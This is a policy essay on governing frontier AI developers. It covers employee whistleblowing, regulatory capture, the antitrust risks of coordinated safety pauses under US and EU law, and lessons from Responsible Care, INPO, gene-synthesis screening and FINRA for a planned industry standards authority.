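The other four duties depend on what a company chooses to record and disclose. Employees may be the only people who know that a register is incomplete or that a manager delayed a report. But they have a lot to lose by speaking up, since much of their pay may be in company shares.

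In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. After the report, OpenAI said it would not enforce these terms and released former staff from them. The agreement also restricted former employees from revealing that it existed, so if they had all kept to it, nobody outside the company would have known to object.

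SB 53 now bars frontier developers from preventing or punishing certain disclosures about catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law specifically protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something strange may have to rely on more general employment law. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues in September 2026. Internal processes are often the fastest way to fix a problem, but they work poorly for complaints about the executives who run them.

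A code could extend protection to everyone who works on the models:

> No agreement will prevent a current or former employee or contractor from telling the named regulator about a suspected danger to the public or breach of this code. A member will publish the standard terms of its employment and departure agreements. Each year it will publish how many concerns it received and how many it resolved. If it dismisses someone within a year after they raise a concern, an outside reviewer will examine the reason.

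Anyone could check the published terms, and a former employee who had signed different terms could show those to the regulator. Retaliation is harder to detect because a company can deny someone a promotion or interesting work without dismissing them. The reviewer would catch only the clearest cases. The clause protects disclosures to a regulator but not to the press, so that staff can report a dangerous capability without publishing instructions for using it.

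### Whether close contact favours large companies

Critics object that working closely with officials makes it easier for large developers to shape rules that burden smaller competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often acquire regulation and have it designed mainly for their own benefit. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October 2025.

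If mandatory testing cost $5 million per model, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it to test one model, while a company with $10 million would spend half. The larger company might support the requirement out of concern for safety and still gain a competitive advantage from it.

Policymakers need to work closely with developers, and some sensible proposals reflect this. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies help define the incidents they will have to report. The Australian review suggests secondments and staff exchanges with frontier developers. It also suggests that the government encourage these companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, so that it has more influence over them. But the companies could easily gain influence over the government too, since a minister who has just announced a new laboratory may hesitate to penalise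 its owner.

One reply is to exempt small companies. Amodei's testing requirement would apply only above a threshold of computing power, and SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This protects most startups, but a newcomer that raises enough money to train a frontier model could cross a computing threshold before it has any customers. A small company might also build a dangerous model with computing power below the threshold.

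The objection also applies much more to some duties than to others. A short incident report costs little, and publishing a lobbying document costs almost nothing. Testing before release is expensive and gives incumbents the most opportunity to shut others out. A public institute could reduce this advantage by testing small companies' models for free and by using tests that the largest developers did not write alone.

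Capture can also make rules too weak, as safety advocates feared Anthropic's draft bill would. Excluding companies from the discussion wouldn't solve either problem, because they know the most about their models. Officials need enough expertise to notice when a company's advice is self-serving. After the November announcement, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to test models and investigate incidents would come from. Until a government has those people, it will have to rely heavily on the judgement of the companies it regulates. Publishing the companies' drafts would at least let smaller developers and independent researchers point out what officials had missed.

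## Cooperating without breaking competition law

Several of the rules proposed so far would require competing companies to agree on when to release their products. The hypothetical rule on outside testing makes both companies wait six weeks, and the clause on government access makes every member wait at least 30 days. Each company has a reason to wait only if the others do. But competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, so such a rule may be unlawful even if its purpose is good. Agreements to share attack data or design tests together carry much less legal risk.

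### How American courts judge an agreement between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover almost any business agreement. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts therefore use two standards. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds of conduct, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering the reasons. Plaintiffs lose most rule-of-reason cases, so the choice of standard often decides the result.

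*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's statement, in a 1984 case about televised college football, that agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se. The Court applied the rule of reason in that case because sports teams can't have a league without some common rules, but it still struck down the limit on broadcasts. AI developers can build models without each other, so they would find it hard to argue that the rule of reason should apply to them.

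A safety justification may not protect an agreement that restricts competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned competitive bidding by its members and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for an industry, although they might be more lenient with AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. Companies would do better to argue that an agreement improves competition, for example because common tests help customers compare models, but it is difficult to defend an agreed delay that way.

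Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company can pause on its own, even if it hopes others will follow. If it agrees with rivals to pause, customers can sue for three times their loss, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government doesn't. Some violations are also crimes. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) cites another Supreme Court case, in which the justices warned that fear of criminal punishment could make businesses avoid useful conduct close to the legal boundary.

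### The European Union's exemption test

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It specifically mentions limits on production and technical development, which would include a pause in training. But it also allows a defence for any agreement, including the kinds that American courts condemn outright. The companies must show that their agreement meets four conditions:

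1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. It contains no restriction that the companies could do without.
4. It leaves substantial competition in the market.

An agreement to wait six weeks for safety tests might meet the first two conditions if it prevented dangerous failures. The third would be harder to meet, because a regulator could ask why each company didn't test its own models without an agreement. If every leading developer joined, they would also have to show what they still competed on.

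Companies have to assess for themselves whether their cooperation complies with EU competition law. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only soft safe harbour for competitors' standards covers sustainability. This is slightly too pessimistic, because the Commission's guidelines also accept most standards if anyone can help write them, the process is transparent and nobody has to comply. The Commission can also write informal letters on novel questions, but these don't bind the courts.

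In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after their technical meetings with Daimler turned into a cartel, in which the three agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission would probably have little sympathy for AI developers who argued that a pause would make their products safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement made cars dirtier. In September 2026 the EU's competition chief said that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

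### Five joint acts ranked by legal risk

The ranking below is a rough judgement for the United States, based mostly on cases from other industries.

| Joint act | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing attack data | Low | The data are technical and say little about prices or plans |
| Designing common test methods | Low | Each company still decides what to do about the results |
| Setting common release standards | Medium | Members could write a standard that keeps smaller rivals out |
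| Refusing to deal with a non-member | High | Rivals together deny a company something it may need |
| Agreeing to delay training or release | Very high | Members directly limit what they produce |

**Sharing attack data.** In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce federal competition law, issued a joint statement on sharing information about cyber threats. They considered such sharing "highly unlikely to lead to a reduction in competition", because the information is usually very technical and quite different from prices or business plans. Warnings about jailbreaks, like those that members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange, are similar. The risk to competition rises if an engineer mentions when the repaired model will go on sale, so a standard form with no space for such remarks is a sensible precaution.

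**Designing common test methods.** Companies can use the same test and still compete to do well on it. The legal risk is greater if they test each other's unreleased models, because each learns what its rival is about to sell. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic used only released models when they tested each other's in 2025. An independent evaluator could test unreleased models and keep the details from rivals.

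**Setting common release standards.** Companies have used safety standards to exclude competitors. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire safety association's meeting with people who would vote against approving plastic pipes. The Supreme Court later held that they could be liable under competition law. Frontier developers could similarly exclude smaller companies by requiring tests that only frontier developers can afford. The risk is lower if smaller companies help to write the standard, the requirements follow from evidence, and each company decides independently whether to comply. If companies promise each other not to release any model that fails, the standard starts to resemble an agreement to delay releases.

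**Refusing to deal with a non-member.** Members might agree not to sell computing power to any developer that rejects their code. In 1961 the Supreme Court considered a similar case. A burner maker complained that gas companies refused to supply gas for burners their industry association hadn't approved, and that its competitors had influenced the association's tests. The Court ruled that such a boycott would be illegal per se if the maker could prove it.

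Courts have since condemned boycotts outright mainly when the group controls something a competitor needs. That could easily apply in AI, since Nvidia and Google, which supply chips and cloud computing, both signed the 2026 Accord. A group that leaves a non-member off its list for jailbreak warnings runs less risk, and it could reduce that risk further by letting any developer join on fair terms.

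**Agreeing to delay training or release.** The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models until safeguards meet an agreed threshold. Felstead compares several versions:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement.
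- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, a court might condemn it as illegal per se.

Notification, verification and penalties make a pause more believable because they give rivals a reason to keep their word, but they also make it easier to attack in court because they help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Even OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it could be challenged in court. Felstead notes that the two companies would presumably have to agree on the terms, and a court might see that agreement as a limit on output.

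The 30-day clause on government access has the same problem if developers adopt it by agreement. A law imposing the wait would be safer. Each company could instead make its own promise to the government institute and none to its rivals, but a court might still infer an agreement if they all adopted identical terms on the same day.

### The guidance in force in late 2026

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on how they would assess collaborations between competitors. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 because they thought the text relied on outdated policies and no longer reflected the law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

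The agencies have since asked for public comments on new guidelines, and several commenters requested protection for AI safety work. The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November, specialists in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still asking for guidance on safety cooperation, which suggests that the agencies hadn't finished.

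In the meantime, companies have to rely on the statutes, court decisions and the 2014 statement on cyber threats, which the agencies kept when they withdrew the guidelines. The statement isn't binding, and it covers only the safest of the five acts.

Restoring the old guidelines unchanged would do little to help frontier developers. The guidelines' main "safety zone" covered collaborations with no more than 20% of a market, and the leading AI companies together almost certainly have more than that. The safety zone also excluded conduct that is illegal per se. Felstead wants new guidelines to describe when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Such guidelines would be more useful, but private plaintiffs could still ask a court to disagree with the agencies.

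### Four lawful routes

| Route | What it requires | Protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review | A full written description before the conduct starts | A letter saying whether the department intends to sue | Customers and states can still sue |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | A notice to both agencies within 90 days of signing | Rule of reason; single instead of treble damages | Excludes limits on output |
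| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | A cybersecurity purpose, and removal of irrelevant personal data | Exemption from competition law | Excludes boycotts and the sharing of competitive plans |
| A new exemption | An act of Congress | Whatever Congress decides | Congress may not act |

A business review suits a plan that is specific and hasn't begun. The Justice Department publishes its letters, so one favourable reply can guide other companies, and the FTC offers similar advisory opinions. But a letter states only the department's present intentions, which can change, and even a favourable one doesn't stop a customer from suing. A group seeking approval for a channel to share attack data would have a good chance of a favourable letter. Officials would probably be much less receptive to a joint pause.

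The National Cooperative Research and Production Act could protect companies that run experiments together or exchange safety research. Companies that file notice under the act limit the damages they can owe to the actual loss, and they may recover their legal costs if they win. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk, through a public, temporary and reviewable process.

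The act also covers organisations that develop voluntary standards, but not the companies that take part in them. To qualify, an organisation needs an open process, a balance of interests, decisions by consensus and a right of appeal. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in September 2026 might not qualify if the three controlled it, so the companies have a legal reason to include smaller developers and outsiders.

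The cybersecurity act gives the strongest protection because it removes liability altogether. It covers signs of a cyber threat and measures against one. A method for stealing model weights probably qualifies, and a jailbreak might, since it defeats a security control. Research on whether a model deceives its users is less likely to qualify. Felstead sees some merit in a broad reading of the act but thinks Congress should add AI explicitly. Congress let the act lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 and then revived it only for short periods, so a company should check that it is in force before relying on it.

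Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. A person familiar with the proposal said it had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The exemption would help mainly with acts that are already fairly safe under competition law. It covers only information sharing, so it would not authorise a joint delay.

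### The dispute over a waiver

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei argued that developers in democratic countries should coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. He called some of this coordination "legally challenging" and said it would need government support. Constantin reports that Amodei asked for a narrow waiver to let competitors discuss safety. Governments would have to permit these discussions but wouldn't have to take part.

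The companies can probably discuss attack data and test methods without a waiver. Permission to talk would not be enough for an agreement to limit the speed of progress, because the companies would also need protection for making and keeping it. The waiver would be most useful for early discussions of how a pause might work, which company lawyers might otherwise forbid because a plaintiff could later use them as evidence.

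OpenAI took a different view. Two days after the essay, Sam Altman said the company would not wait for an exemption or a law. On 15 September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and didn't think they needed a waiver to coordinate on safety. He mentioned airlines as a precedent. Airlines can share information about accidents but can't agree to fly fewer planes, so Lehane was probably right if the three companies were exchanging attack data or designing tests, but not if they were agreeing on how fast to release models.

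Officials in Washington distrusted the request. On the same day as Lehane's remarks, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He was giving his personal opinion, Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. By October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies wanted to keep competitors out.

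Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The ranking partly supports this claim. Companies hardly need an exemption to share attack data or design tests, so a broad exemption would mostly protect release standards, boycotts and delays, which are also the acts that large companies could most easily use against smaller ones.

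The legal obstacle to a joint pause is real, whatever the companies' motives. Felstead opposes a general exemption, yet he concluded in June that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against a coordinated pause. Companies might need an exemption to pause together, but they could also use it as a pretext for other coordination. Congress could limit this abuse by protecting only a published agreement, for a fixed period, and only if an outside body confirms the danger that prompted it.

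Competition lawyers mostly preferred something between a waiver and no action. Evan Miller, of the law firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Most of the specialists the Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance, such as business review letters. One warned that accepting safety as a justification for a loss of competition could lead to accepting many other social and economic justifications. Guidance would probably help most with release standards, where the law is uncertain but not unfavorable. It would help much less with a pause, because the agencies can't stop private lawsuits.

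Four consumers had already filed a class action in California, on 18 September, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The alleged victims include paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). For example, if a court found that a slowdown had cost ten million subscribers $5 a month for a year, their loss would be $600 million and treble damages would be $1.8 billion.

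*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. The complaint contains no leaked documents, and the plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision not to wait as evidence of intent.

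This case looks hard to win on the public statements alone. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators access, which is closer to common testing than to a delay. He also agreed that developers should "pace the frontier", but that phrase sets no date or limit. The several weeks of private talks could be more damaging, depending on what the companies discussed. Even a weak lawsuit could discourage companies from asking for permission, if they expect plaintiffs to use the request against them.

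Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would include speed limits on AI development. Such a law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a binding law aren't conspiring with each other. Rivals can also lobby for it together, since the Supreme Court has long held that joint petitions to government don't violate the Sherman Act. But Congress would have to pass it, and in September, just after Trump called the existential fears about AI "a hoax", Claims Journal considered action on any AI bill unlikely in the near future.

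## Setting up a body that checks and enforces the rules

Companies can agree on a precise rule, have their competition lawyers approve it and still break it. Somebody has to examine the records, decide whether a member has complied and impose consequences for a breach. The founders of such a body must decide who may join, who inspects, what the public learns, how to penalise breaches and who pays. They also need to know what the government will do if the body fails. The chemical, nuclear and DNA synthesis industries made these choices differently, and their experience is useful for judging the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning in September 2026.

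### Chemicals: a code without inspectors

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the accidents of careless ones. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

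The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets for results. For example, members had to pursue an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but a company could meet this by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

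In 2000, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members had become cleaner. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of these firms took part in Responsible Care, and by 1996 the number had grown to 160. The method had four steps:

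1. Weight each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. A pound of arsenic, for instance, counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.
2. Estimate how much a facility of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit in that year.
3. Subtract this estimate from the facility's actual emissions. A positive result meant that it was dirtier than its peers.
4. Combine the results for each firm's facilities, and compare how members and non-members changed from year to year.

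Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but after 1989 non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed outside pressure towards companies that hadn't joined.

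The evidence that Responsible Care failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, membership no longer had a significant effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants, but in separate work they found that membership reduced accidents. Perhaps companies took accidents more seriously because explosions damage their own plants, whereas pollution mostly harms other people.

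### Why the code attracted free riders

Customers and officials could see that a company belonged to Responsible Care but not how hard it was trying. A company that spent heavily on cleaner equipment could use the same logo as one that only signed the forms.

This made membership especially attractive to companies with bad records, a problem economists call adverse selection. Such companies had the most to fear from lawsuits, regulators and campaigners, and membership offered some protection. After an accident, a member could argue that it had followed accepted industry practice. Once a company had joined, it could also reduce its efforts with little risk that anyone would notice, a problem economists call moral hazard.

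Companies could free ride from outside as well. Jennifer Nash, writing for the National Academies, points out that firms often benefit from a trade association's lobbying without joining it. If Responsible Care improved the whole industry's reputation, companies outside it benefited too, without paying or changing anything. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding as separate challenges. A founder therefore needs a remedy for each: checking companies before they join, inspecting them afterwards, and offering a benefit that only members receive.

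The association also had a reason to settle for appearances. Its members had created the programme to protect the industry's reputation, and King and Lenox note that a trade association can do that by changing what people think instead of fixing the problem. A fishing community can't protect its fish stocks this way, because the fish will run out whatever people believe. AI developers are more like the chemical companies, because they can protect their reputation without fixing the problem, at least until a serious accident.

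### What changed with outside certification

The chemical industry responded to the criticism. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The trade association later required every member to have an outside auditor certify its management system. In the trade magazine Chemical Processing, Basta called it "remarkable" that the programme had come to require compliance and auditing.

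King later came to view Responsible Care more favourably. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that his research with Lenox helped the programme "achieve its promise", and cites a federal report that credits them with a direct role. He finds that effective programmes face pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, have impartial checks on compliance, and give members a forum to revise the rules.

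Certification made it harder for companies to join and then do nothing. But King and Basta describe better procedures, and King also describes his own influence, so neither gives much evidence that certified companies polluted less. An auditor who certifies a management system confirms that a company sets targets, trains its staff and follows up on problems, but the company may have chosen easy targets. The White House Accord has the same weakness, so an AI body would have to set minimum tests and thresholds itself, as well as check that each company follows its own procedures.

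### Nuclear power: inspectors with a regulator behind them

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended that the nuclear industry set and police its own standards of excellence. American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

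INPO inspects each plant about every two years. A team of around twenty people, including experienced staff from other companies, spends about two weeks there. These outside staff know what a well-run control room looks like, and they can take good ideas back to their own plants. The team watches operators at work, follows maintenance jobs and interviews managers. INPO then gives the plant an overall score from 1, the best, to 5.

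The industry's chief executives see the scores, but the public doesn't. At an annual meeting they learn how every plant has performed, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses it endangers. Operators depend on each other's safety, as the political scientist Joseph Rees describes in his 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. An accident at one plant could turn the public against the whole industry, and federal law requires every operator to contribute if the damage exceeds the insurance of the plant that caused it.

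Poor scores also cost operators money, because their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes the scores into account when it sets premiums. Leaving INPO to avoid inspection isn't practical, because the company insures only INPO members.

### The Peach Bottom case

INPO's limits became clear at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO inspectors had criticised the plant for years, but the company's managers did not do enough in response. On 31 March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty.

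The company prepared a plan for reopening. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a scathing letter to the company's leadership, blaming senior management as well as the operators. The letter became public, and the company's chairman and president left soon afterwards. The reactors did not restart until 1989.

INPO recognised the problem early and helped to force out the executives responsible, which supporters of self-regulation can cite in its favour. But INPO had criticised the plant privately for years with little effect. Its letter had much more effect when the plant was already closed and the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen it. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown.

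Rees considers INPO highly successful, but King and Lenox list several advantages it had over Responsible Care. It had fewer members, and government regulation limited the economic competition between them. It also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", meaning that the NRC could punish a company that ignored INPO.

AI developers have the advantage of being few, but they compete with each other more than electricity companies did. An electricity company in Pennsylvania lost no customers in the 1980s by showing its control room to an engineer from Georgia. OpenAI would take a much greater risk if it let Google's engineers examine an unreleased model. A body that inspects AI developers could copy INPO's regular visits and rankings, but it would need permanent inspectors who don't work for a competitor.

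INPO's confidential scores may encourage operators to be frank with inspectors, but they also prevent outsiders from noticing when the inspectors have been too generous. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant for years.

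### DNA synthesis: a choice between two codes

Laboratories can buy custom DNA from specialist companies. A few customers might want genetic material from a dangerous virus or bacterium, so responsible companies check both the customer and the order. In the late 2000s the International Association Synthetic Biology, a group of mostly small German firms, drafted a code for these checks. Under the code, a human expert would examine every order that the screening software flagged.

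In 2009 two larger companies, DNA2.0 in California and GeneArt in Germany, proposed a cheaper method. Software would compare orders with a fixed list, which would greatly reduce the need for experts. This would have been faster and easier to apply uniformly, but critics thought it less safe. The industry now faced the possibility of two competing codes. A company that chose the stricter one would have higher costs than rivals that followed the looser one and could still call themselves responsible.

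The stricter approach won. The association adopted its code in November 2009. Later that month five leading companies, including DNA2.0 and GeneArt, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and published their own protocol, which also required expert review. The dispute had attracted press coverage, large customers had reputations to protect, and the US government was about to publish guidance. It is hard to say which of these mattered most, but the companies chose between the codes while outsiders were watching, and outsiders could easily understand the difference, which was whether a human expert looked at suspicious orders.

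Members of the consortium have to pay for software, expert staff, customer checks and years of record-keeping, and they may lose impatient customers. The price of DNA has fallen much faster than the cost of an expert's time, so screening tends to take a growing share of the price. A rule that companies accept easily at first can therefore become a burden. Suppose that one order in twenty needs an hour of review, and that an hour costs $60. Review then adds an average of $3 per order, which is 1% of a $300 order but 10% of a $30 order.

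The consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Companies outside it can save the cost of screening and charge less. Members can't do much about this themselves, since a joint refusal to deal with non-members could break competition law.

Governments can do more. In 2010 the US health department published guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA, but compliance was voluntary. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. Screening, which had put suppliers at a competitive disadvantage, would have become a requirement for selling to a large group of customers, much as NIH grants had once encouraged laboratories to follow the recombinant DNA guidelines. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90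 days, and they missed the deadline. Companies that had invested in screening to reach federally funded customers could no longer be sure that it would give them an advantage.

### FINRA and its legal backing

The planners of the AI Standards Authority modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American brokerage firms, which buy and sell investments for customers. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and licenses the people who work for them. It can fine or suspend firms and brokers, or bar them from the industry, and it publishes their disciplinary records so that customers can look them up. Fees from the firms provide most of its income, but its board has more public members than industry members.

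FINRA's power comes from federal law. A firm that trades investments for the public generally has to join, so it can't escape a penalty by resigning. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and inspects its work.

Even with these powers, FINRA has missed serious misconduct. It and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm without discovering his enormous fraud, which came to light in 2008. The SEC also missed it. Courts have also limited what a private regulator may do alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body with no powers granted by law would avoid this problem because its members would have agreed to its penalties by contract, but a member could end the contract.

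### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The idea for the AI body came from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. On 14 July 2026 he proposed a US-led standards organisation modelled on FINRA instead of a new federal agency, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The organisation would test the most powerful systems before their release. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

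The three companies first wanted the government to take part. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

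The working group has planned four main functions:

1. Support testing by outside organisations before a developer releases a model.
2. Write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
3. Turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards of practice.
4. Set qualifications for independent auditors.

A common reporting rule and a shared interpretation of earlier promises would fix two of the main weaknesses in the companies' existing agreements. But the companies have borrowed FINRA's structure without the legal powers that make it work. Stan notes that the Authority's enforcement powers remain undefined, and a developer could presumably refuse to join, or quit after a bad inspection.

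| Body | Do companies have to join? | Who checks them | Main pressure to comply | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Only to belong to the trade association | The companies themselves | Embarrassment among peers | None in the programme |
| INPO | In practice, partly for insurance | INPO's staff and other operators' staff | Rankings and insurance premiums | The NRC can close a plant |
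| Gene Synthesis Consortium | No | Mostly the companies themselves | Customers' expectations | Guidance, and a purchasing rule under revision |
| FINRA | Yes, by law | FINRA's examiners | Fines, suspensions and bans | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals |
| Standards Authority, as planned | Undecided | Qualified outside auditors, and perhaps the Authority | Undecided | No oversight |

The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members thought it lacked the resources to keep up. If both tested models, they could check each other's results, but each might also assume that the other had examined a difficult problem.

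Membership was also unsettled. The Authority would decide which models count as frontier models and need evaluation. 李 reports that the first round probably wouldn't include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Leaving them out at first might be reasonable if their models are less dangerous, but it would exclude Meta, a powerful company whose chief executive had opposed the body.

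The choice of leaders will affect how independent the Authority is. The three companies reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. They also discussed the former White House science adviser Arati Prabhakar and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice for senior posts. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advises the government's testing centre and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Christiano knows the subject very well, but he would have to step aside from decisions about OpenAI or leave the foundation's board. The companies had not formally contacted some of these people.

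### The critics of the plan

Some critics think the Authority would have too much power to favor the leading labs. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Developers of open models have similar worries, since a standard designed around three companies' products could exclude everyone else's.

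Others think such a body would be too weak. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, Stan reports, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised it. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to show they are responding to public concern. The doubt is reasonable, since three of the Forum's four founders are now planning a second body with overlapping aims.

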